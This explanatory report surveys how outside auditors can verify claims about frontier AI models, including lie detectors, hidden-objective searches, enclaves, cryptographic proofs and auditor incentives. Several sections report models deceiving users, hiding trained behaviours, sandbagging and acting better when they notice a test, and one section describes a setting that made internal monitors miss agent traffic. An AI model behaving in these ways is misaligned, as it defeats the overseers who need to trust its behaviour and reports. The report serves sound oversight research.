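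In the first task, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, meaning how much more often a model outputs "yes" for one group of people than for another. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no models with gaps of different sizes and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 answers at a time. For all but the smallest auditors, more answers cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using a larger auditor cut it by 2 to 10 points, while letting the auditor see inside the model cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

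The gap in approval rates between two groups depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it by querying the model. If the auditor submits 50 loan applications from each group and about half are approved, the standard error of the measured gap is 10 percentage points. With 5,000 from each group, it falls to 1 point. Unlimited free queries therefore give a fairness auditor most of what is useful, even if the company refuses to open its model.

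In the second task, the auditor had to tell honest answers from swapped ones. The auditor might ask how the model would treat one loan applicant, and a cheating developer would report the model's decision on another. The substitute was the most similar case that the model had decided the other way with about the same confidence.

Goyal and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

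An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, however much data or computing power it had, because a bare "yes" is equally plausible for either applicant. On average, seeing the model's raw score (its confidence before rounding to yes or no) added 0.08. The network layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still held information about the applicant that later layers had lost.

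Those averages add up to only about 0.69, although they include runs with very little data. The simulated developer also passed on the substitute's real internal values. A more determined cheat might invent them, though Goyal and colleagues think that would be harder than changing a single answer. If a model is already on sale, an auditor can more simply ask the same questions through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers. This isn't possible for a model the company uses only internally.

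### Detecting lies

The third task used real language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Users asked the models whether statements were true, and the models had hidden instructions either to answer honestly or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model instructed to deceive gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the hidden instructions.

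Without access to any internal layers, the auditor's average AUROC rose from about 0.73 with 100 transcripts to 0.90 with 3,000. With access to the internal layer nearest the output, it was 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Adding that layer therefore improved the score slightly more than increasing the number of transcripts thirtyfold. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. If this holds more widely, a company could give auditors most of the benefit by sharing the activations of a single layer, without sharing its weights.

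The auditor scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral from the text alone, and Mistral was the only model where several deeper layers kept helping. A rule based on tests of one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

Goyal and colleagues then tested the trained auditors on other kinds of lies. In one, a model denied knowing an answer when the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. In the last, it claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For the changed answers, the scores on Llama and Mistral were 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. More training data often made performance on unfamiliar lies worse. The auditor had probably learned to recognise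 the instruction to lie, or something else particular to the first set-up, rather than lying in general.

Impressive figures for lie detectors therefore warrant caution. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which detectors that read activations scored between 0.96 and 0.999, and caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, most flags could be wrong. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, a detector that catches 95 per cent of lies will flag 950 lies and 9,990 honest replies in a million, so fewer than one flag in ten will be right. Nobody can say in advance whether a new model's lies will resemble the ones the detector learned from.

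The first two experiments used tiny models and artificial data, and the third used lies that researchers had prompted. Other kinds of auditor might also do better with the same resources. Still, the experiments are good evidence against the idea that any increase in access improves every audit.

### Searching for a hidden objective

The best-known evidence for the value of deep access comes from an auditing game that Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and teams with different levels of access tried to identify it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

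The game involved one model, and the successful auditors had access to its weights and its training data. Seth and Sankarapu credit tools for interpreting the model's internals, but a team that can also read the training data may find the objective there. The result doesn't show how a team with only the weights would have done.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model with different tools and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

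The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model. It used a second AI model to write many fragments of plain text for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations did less well. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, meant to push the model's activations toward honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent.

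These results weaken the case for access less than they appear to. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often failed to use good evidence. A skilled person might get more from the same tools. Access to the training data may have been decisive in the earlier game, and none of these tools provided it. Even the best black-box method would require the developer's cooperation, because an ordinary chat service does not let customers make a model continue raw text.

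Success also depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool found more than 80 per cent of the behaviours that models had learned from documents, but helped much less with the others. An auditor of a real model will not know which case applies, or whether there is anything to find, so cannot tell how reassuring it is when a search finds nothing.

A model may also hide what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors tried to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. They misjudged most of the models, even when they could read activations. But retraining the underperforming models on one correct answer to a test question restored their full ability. Honest models sometimes improved too, so a better score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. An auditor who only wants to know how dangerous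 a model could be does not need that proof. Permission to retrain a model therefore seems more valuable for judging its abilities than permission to look inside it.

### Apollo Research's case for going deeper

Many models recognise when they are being tested, so Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should assume test awareness always affects their results. It argues that they should therefore receive the model's raw reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and permission to retrain it. Where there is reason to suspect test awareness, they should also receive the model's activations.

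Apollo supports this with an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. When the researchers deleted passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, the rate at which it took covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. This is strong evidence that o3 took fewer covert actions when it thought it was being tested. The researchers had to edit the model's reasoning, which customers cannot do, but they did not need access to its weights or activations.

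The argument for giving auditors access to activations is that a model can be aware it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for awareness that the model wrote down. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with test awareness in two models, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. An auditor who could read only the written reasoning would have missed most of this. However, the detectors for test awareness may share the lie detectors' weakness and miss forms of awareness they were not built to find.

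Apollo has a stake in this proposal. It says it tests models before release for all the leading developers, and it specialises in testing for deception, so it would benefit from a rule that gave evaluators more access. It wrote the piece with AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, which promotes auditing. But readers don't have to trust Apollo to accept its most useful proposal. If a company's own staff relied on some form of access to reach a conclusion, outside evaluators should get the equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need it. For example, a company that has already built a way to suppress a model's awareness of being tested cannot easily argue that the method is worthless or impractical. The rule doesn't help when the company's own tests were superficial.

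### Why developers hold back

Developers' main worries about auditors are that someone will steal the model, that competitors will learn how it was built, and that users' private conversations will leak. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, matched types of access to security risks. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Google supported the project. The table shows some of their ratings, with a dash where they gave none.

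| Type of access | Theft of the model | Copying of its methods | Tampering | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and seeing outputs | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| Reading weights and activations | High | Medium | – | High |
| Changing weights or safeguards | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High |
| Internal test results | – | Medium | Low | High |

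Even the shallowest access carries some risk, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers it gets (distillation). Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's internal structure. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the model the riskiest kind of access, since someone could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. That permission includes retraining, which is one of the most useful things an auditor can ask for.

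Their ratings are informed opinion, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Few of their real examples involve outside evaluators. The closest is Meta's LLaMA model. Meta gave copies to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. If auditors instead work through the developer's own servers, the developer doesn't have to give out copies of the weights.

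Having auditors work on its premises gives the company even more control. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that a company can supervise visiting evaluators, restrict what they take away, and bar them from joining a competitor for a time. But visitors may come across secrets unrelated to their task, and they take up staff time that would otherwise go to the product. Hardware and cryptographic methods, the subject of the next section, may let auditors check some facts without seeing the secrets.

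To protect users' privacy, auditors can often work from counts or small samples with the names removed. To answer Mestre's question, they could search for his team's text with the team's consent and report only whether they found it, without reading anyone else's.

Outsiders should give no weight to fear of lawsuits or bad publicity as a reason for refusing access. That fear is understandable, but it is not a security risk, and if anything it makes refusal more suspicious. Auditors also have to hide their tests from developers who might train on them. The AI Security Institute wants guarantees that companies will not record its queries, and it uses code names for the companies and models it tests.

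### Which claims need deep access

With enough outputs, and no other access, auditors can test much of what developers claim about a model's ability and fairness. To test a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, they also need a version without safeguards and permission to retrain it. A developer can provide both on its own machines and delete the altered copy afterwards, which addresses much of the risk that Hurel and colleagues identify. Giving auditors the weights as well would add a lot of risk for what may be a small gain.

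To check claims about training data and internal practice, auditors need deep access to the company but little or no access to the model. They need records, the freedom to choose which ones to examine, and interviews with staff without a manager present. Developers and auditors spend much of their effort arguing over access to activations and weights, yet decision logs may contain fewer trade secrets and help answer more of the public's questions.

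Access to activations matters most for verifying claims that a model is not deceiving its users, has no hidden objective, or behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. Auditors should probably have the training data too. Even with both, auditors who find nothing can honestly report only that result, the methods they used, and how well those methods worked on models with known faults. No auditor can currently establish that a model has no hidden objective, so a developer that cites such an audit as proof is overstating the result.

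## Cryptographic and hardware proofs of claims about confidential models

A company can prove what its model scored on a test without handing the model to an auditor. Users can then check that the service they reach runs the same model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of such a protocol, built at the University of Cambridge.

### From a fingerprint to a checked answer

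The company begins by publishing a hash of its model, a short fingerprint computed from the weights. Changing a single weight gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second model with the same one. Tinfoil (2026), which runs AI models on protected hardware, uses a version called a Merkle tree. Its software splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly combines and hashes the results until one hash remains. A computer can check any block against that final hash without rereading the whole file.

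At this stage an outsider needs to trust only the hash function. But the fingerprint doesn't show that the company sells this model, or that it made the model the way it describes. A dishonest company could also train the model on the test questions before publishing the fingerprint. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the auditor choose the questions only after the company has committed to its weights.

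Next, the auditor's test has to run on the model with that fingerprint. Schnabl and colleagues use an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The company sends in its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in encrypted questions and scoring code. The enclave's software hashes all of this, runs the test and releases only an overall result. Both sides have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and the software inside the enclave. They also depend on the auditor to write a good test, because the enclave would certify a score even if the questions were useless. The result can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

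The hardware then signs an attestation that ties the result to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and the enclave's software publishes it in a public log. The company cannot change the result later or attach it to another model, but it could still audit several models and advertise the best result. The log would expose this only if it recorded every run and the company could not cut the connection before a bad result reached the log.

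When a user asks the model something, another enclave loads the company's model, compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. The user's software checks the enclave's attestation before sending the question. Each answer carries a signature linking it to the question, the model and the audit result. This also works for closed models, which the statistical identity tests described earlier cannot cover.

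A dishonest company can still cheat at this last step. If it writes the app that is supposed to check the attestation, it can leave out the check, and few users would notice. It can also rewrite the system prompt, remove a filter or give the model new tools, and the hash of the weights will still match. An attestation reveals such changes only if it also covers those parts of the product. Much of an agent that reads email and browses the web lies outside any enclave.

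The Cambridge prototype was slow because it ran in Amazon enclaves without graphics chips (GPUs), which normally run AI models. It ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 1.84 tokens a second, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary GPU ran the uncompressed model at 202 tokens a second for $0.12. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9 for the uncompressed one. The protocol lets a company audit a compressed model and serve the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike.

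### Confidential computing

This use of protected hardware is generally called confidential computing, and newer versions include GPUs. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), Nvidia's version slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7 per cent and a 70-billion-parameter one by almost nothing.

Hardware attestation relies on secret keys that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to sign hashes of the software it has loaded, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature. The person checking also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so that a company cannot reuse an old attestation. A hash alone shows only that the machine runs some fixed program. To identify the program, someone has to build it from published source code and get the same hash.

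Physical attacks are the main known weakness. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its H100 chip protects against. That may be acceptable to a customer who only wants privacy from a large cloud provider, but it is more worrying in an audit, because a developer that wants to deceive the auditor may own the building the machine is in. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a meeting held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, suggests enclosures that prevent or record tampering. It also notes that current systems are generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

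Ordinary software mistakes can also defeat an enclave. Meta uses enclaves to process WhatsApp messages for AI features such as summaries without being able to read them. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed that system and found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that attackers could have used them to bypass the privacy guarantees (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

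It also matters who decides which software is trustworthy. In Anthropic's design for confidential inference, whoever runs the server that hands out decryption keys makes that decision. If the developer runs it, outsiders must still trust the developer. Anthropic says it is exploring arrangements in which other parties would validate the code and run their own key servers.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

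Since 2024, Apple has used attestation to support its privacy promises for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple promises that it does not keep the data and that its staff cannot read it. The company publishes the software its servers run and records the hashes in a public log that it can add to but not secretly edit. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Apple has also released source code for some components, given researchers a way to run the server software on a Mac, and offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws.

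Outsiders can check Apple's promise not to collect data secretly through its server software. To break that promise, Apple would have to publish the offending program where researchers could find it, or run software missing from the public log, which users' devices should reject. However, Apple also designs the server chips and writes the phone software that does the checking, so it would not need another company's help to deceive users. The promise also covers only privacy, so a user whose phone has verified the server still doesn't know whether the model's answers are accurate or safe.

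### Google's double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which neither side could see the other's secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on Google's cloud. AVERI used questions from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the questions or answers, and the testers could not see the weights. OpenMined wrote the software that coordinated the test. Its 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used a small public model, GPT-2, and five rows of public data, so neither side had secrets to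 protect.

Both sides had to approve all the code before it ran. The design lets each side redact secret parts of the code, as long as those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The pilot did not fully meet that standard. Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so some of the code could not be inspected or checked against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders could not independently reproduce every build of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

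The larger problem is that Google was both the cloud provider and the developer of the model in this test. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave is secure if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. An evaluator who trusted Google to keep its word gained useful protection against accidental leaks of the questions into training data, but one who suspected Google of cheating gained less. Using another company's cloud would help, though Google might be reluctant to send its weights there.

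Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about Gemini's safety. They found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing costs do.

### A proposal for deeper audits

The pilot gave testers only the model's answers. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, would also use enclaves for white-box audits, in which auditors study the model's internal computations. A standard interface would give them analytical signals but not the weights. A separate system would control what left the enclave, since an auditor who could export unlimited internal data might use it to copy the model. The proposal includes three ways of dividing trust between the parties, so that a developer could choose one it found acceptable.

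The enclave technology is ready, according to the proposal, but the interface still has to be built and tested. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that the interface might need to expose only one internal layer for lie detection.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on protected hardware. Along with the model's answer, the company produces a file that it could not feasibly have made if the answer had come from different weights. Anyone can check the file, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

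Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Redoing the calculation in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes three million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, because the company could not predict *r*.

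Proof systems extend this idea to the whole model. The company commits to the model's intermediate values, and random challenges then test whether those values are consistent with each other. Random numbers hide the real values from the checker.

The table compares three systems. Sable, from the company MoonMath.ai, is the subject of *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). The figures for Anthropic's FlashProve come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the older zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

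| System | Model tested | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 0.2 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |

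Producing a proof with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as long, measured against different serving software. Sable is useful mainly for models whose weights are already public, since about 19,000 of its proofs would contain enough information to reconstruct the weights. FlashProve handles a much larger model, Maverick, but only about 17 billion of Maverick's parameters are active for any one token.

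Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents provable inference as a defence against services that secretly substitute a cheaper model and against attackers who tamper with replies. Anthropic demonstrated it on an open model from Meta, so nobody can yet use it to check a claim about Claude.

FlashProve's proofs are also limited in scope. Solberg, who works on the competing system, writes that by default each proof covers only one token, the one the model ranks as most likely to come next. An optional setting covers every token in a reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve does not check the random choices that models normally make between likely words, and a reply that the company cut short would still pass. Sable covers all of these.

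Both systems also prove the outputs of a slightly different model from the one a company would normally serve. Ordinary AI hardware rounds differently depending on the order of its calculations, so both systems convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic. The converted Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. For FlashProve, the choices differed at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If a company proved its audit results on the converted model but sold the original, the proof would not cover the model its customers used. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) is trying to prove the output of unmodified commercial serving software, but one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

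The proof software can also have mistakes. Anthropic used the proof assistant Lean to verify FlashProve's protocol, but Pogorelec reports that the company does not guarantee that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Anthropic has published the code, so others can look for discrepancies and rerun the measurements. Outsiders could not do this when the start-up Attestable announced in August that it could prove 53 tokens a second on a 31-billion-parameter model. According to noze, Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that outsiders could run.

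### Choosing between hardware and proofs

Proofs take too much computation to attach to every answer, but an audit needs far fewer of them. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each in about 2.6 hours. The single-token limit would hardly matter, because each answer is one letter.

Random checks would also make proofs affordable for a public service. Suppose a company answers a million questions and must then supply proofs for 1,000 of the answers, which an outsider picks at random. At 72 times the normal cost, the proofs would add about 7 per cent to its computing bill. If it had used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of answers, the chance that all 1,000 checks missed the substitution would be about 1 in 23,000. The company would have to record its answers before learning which ones would be checked, and serve the version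 of the model that the proof covers.

Enclaves require much less computation than cryptographic proofs and can hide both the company's model and the auditor's questions. In the proof systems described here, the company runs the model and therefore sees the questions. An auditor who wants to reuse a secret test has good reason to choose an enclave. A proof is better for a public test or when the auditor suspects that the company could tamper with the hardware.

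### Proving what a model was trained on

Hashes can also record what was in a training set. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) explores how companies could commit to their training data so that they can later prove whether it contained a particular item. One method is to hash every document, sort the hashes and build a Merkle tree from the sorted list. To prove that a document is absent, the company reveals the two neighbouring hashes that the document's hash would have fallen between. Even with a billion documents, it needs to supply only about 30 more hashes for each neighbour, and none of the documents. Someone has to check that the list is in order, because a dishonest company could hide an entry by putting it in the wrong place.

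If Anthropic had published such a fingerprint when it trained Mythos 5, it could have answered part of Mestre's complaint without disclosing its records. But a hash matches only identical text. If a company removed names from a conversation or split it up before training, a search for the original would wrongly suggest that the text was absent. A dishonest company could also publish the fingerprint of a clean dataset and train on a different one.

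To rule that out, the company would have to prove how it trained the model. Liang and colleagues cite a system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years to prove, and large language models can be thousands of times bigger. Even a complete proof would cover only one training run. If the run started from an earlier model's weights, the company would have to account for that model's training data too.

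Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving a claim about the finished model instead. The company commits to its weights, the auditor picks some text, and the company proves how well the model predicts it. Unusually good predictions can be a sign that the model saw the text in training. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations on 512 tokens took 131 seconds, and this time does not depend on how long the model was trained.

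Mestre could ask for this test on one of his team's unpublished drafts, using similar drafts by other biologists for comparison. If the model predicted his team's draft much better than the others, that would support his suspicion, though it would not show how the text had reached Anthropic. If it predicted them all about equally well, that would be only weak evidence in Anthropic's favour, because models memorise so little. The protocol would also require Mestre to give Anthropic the draft before the test.

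## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and who controls the report

Hardware and cryptography can show that a test ran on a particular model, but people decide which test to run, who runs it and who reads the result. A developer that hires its own auditor makes or influences most of those decisions.

Suppose the software that monitors a developer's internal agents misses a third of their harmful actions, and an audit could reveal this. Any one of five decisions could still keep the public from learning of it.

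| Decision | How a true finding disappears | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The developer picks a firm with a reputation for leniency, or one without the skill to find the fault | An outside body assigns the auditor from a list of qualified firms |
| Who sets the scope | The contract covers the public chatbot and leaves out internal agents | The auditor can ask to widen the scope, and the report lists what the developer refused |
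| Who pays | The auditor softens the finding to keep the client, or skips tests that the fee does not cover | A common fund pays a fixed and adequate fee, and a second auditor repeats some of the work |
| Who can redact (remove material before publication) | The developer cuts the failure rate as a security secret | The contract allows cuts only on narrow grounds, and the auditor states whether they affect the conclusions |
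| Who decides on publication | The report goes to the board and stays there | Both sides agree on publication before the work starts |

If an unwelcome finding has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each of five decisions, it has about a 33 per cent chance of reaching the public. Guaranteeing publication would raise that only to 41 per cent, because the finding could still be dropped at any of the four earlier decisions.

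### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, provides unusually direct evidence of how selection and payment affect auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, the most polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit of their emissions, and many of them hired and paid private firms to do it. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit that could cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking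 all the readings.

The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
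4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants still chose and paid their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges re-checked a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73 per cent as just below it. In the re-checks, 59 per cent of the plants were over the limit and only 19 per cent were just below it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal.

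The new system cut false reports of this kind by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some dishonesty remained: auditors still reported 39 per cent of soot and dust readings as just below the limit, while the re-checks found 14 per cent there. Better auditors cannot explain the improvement, because several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported legal readings 18 percentage points less often at plants the researchers had assigned to it.

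About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced the limits probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the estimate.

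Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not part of the randomised design.

They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year in profit from a client and expects to keep the client for five years if its reports are favourable. An honest but unfavourable report would then cost it $1 million. If an overseer re-checks a fifth of all reports and always catches a false one, the penalty must exceed $5 million to make honesty more profitable. If the overseer also assigns the auditors and pays them the same whatever they find, the auditor gains nothing from a false report, so a small penalty is enough unless the client offers a bribe. Assignment would still fail if the fee were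 too low to cover the cost of the readings.

### What carries over to AI

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. Commercial AI auditing works the same way, so it has the same conflict of interest. Because the same audit firms behaved differently under the two systems, it seems more useful to ask what an AI auditor would lose by reporting a serious fault than to ask whether it is honest.

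Repeating an audit is harder in AI. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument ten days later, and a second evaluator could rerun a sample of an AI auditor's tests if the developer kept the exact version of the model. But many of an AI auditor's conclusions, such as whether a company reviews its agents' work carefully enough, are judgements on which two honest auditors could disagree. A bonus for agreeing with the second auditor might lead the first to guess what the second would write.

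Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, but few organisations can examine a leading AI developer. A random draw might include only three or four candidates, some of which might have a conflict of interest. An auditor also needs time to learn a company's systems. For similar reasons, Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors might need assignments longer than a year.

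The largest difference between auditing Gujarat's plants and auditing AI developers may be the regulator. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down, but more truthful audits still did little to change the behaviour of plants that expected only a warning letter. A truthful audit of an AI developer may have just as little effect if nobody can penalise the company for the findings.

The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment does not show whether companies would willingly pay into one.

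### Scope, and evaluators who work inside the company

An auditor contracted only to test a chatbot will not find faults in how the company monitors its own AI agents. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators work on the developer's premises, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to that of employees in comparable roles. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

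METR's test at Anthropic in March 2026 shows what evaluators can find this way. METR found that changing one software setting made Anthropic's systems misclassify traffic from internal agents, so the monitors became much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator working from documents or an imperfect copy of the system could easily have missed it.

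Employees may also tell on-site reviewers things in conversation that they would not put through formal channels, including concerns they have not raised with management. On this point, Charnock and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Homewood and colleagues on third-party compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

A developer can still set a narrow scope when evaluators work inside the company. METR's test covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring systems. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether the models pursue the aims their developers intended. They also want the developer to provide any other information the evaluators request, or give them a specific reason for refusing. If the evaluators published the refusals and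 the reasons given, readers could judge those reasons.

A developer that decides when evaluators visit can invite them when its systems are in good order. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators be present continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. They would accept regular visits of flexible length as an interim measure.

But a long stay can weaken an evaluator's independence. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. An evaluator who spends two years alongside a company's safety team may come to find its compromises reasonable, and may hope for a job there.

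A temporary ban on evaluators joining a competitor mainly protects trade secrets. One of the rules Charnock and colleagues cite as a model would do more for independence. It bars some senior American bank examiners, for a year, from accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Replacing evaluators every few years would also help, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

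### Redaction, publication and withdrawal

Charnock and colleagues list four options for what the public might learn about an assessment: nothing, only that it took place, a summary, or a detailed report. Announcing only that an assessment took place is close to a reputational display. A summary gives the main conclusions but may leave out the evidence readers need to judge them.

Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months, covering the scope, findings, evidence, main uncertainties, and any recommendations the developer has not yet acted on.

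Developers have good reasons to keep some material out of such reports. If METR had published exact instructions for exploiting the flaw at Anthropic before the company fixed it, an attacker or a misbehaving agent could have used them. Charnock and colleagues would let the developer read the report first and remove sensitive information on narrow grounds. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the missing material mattered to the conclusions. This safeguard takes little effort and helps readers judge how much to trust the report without revealing any secrets.

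Companies also worry that an assessment could be used against them in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them. An evaluator can promise to warn the developer of any legal demand for the evaluator's records and to ask the court to keep sensitive parts confidential. Beyond that, Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept the risk, because people would not be reassured by an assessment that could never embarrass the company.

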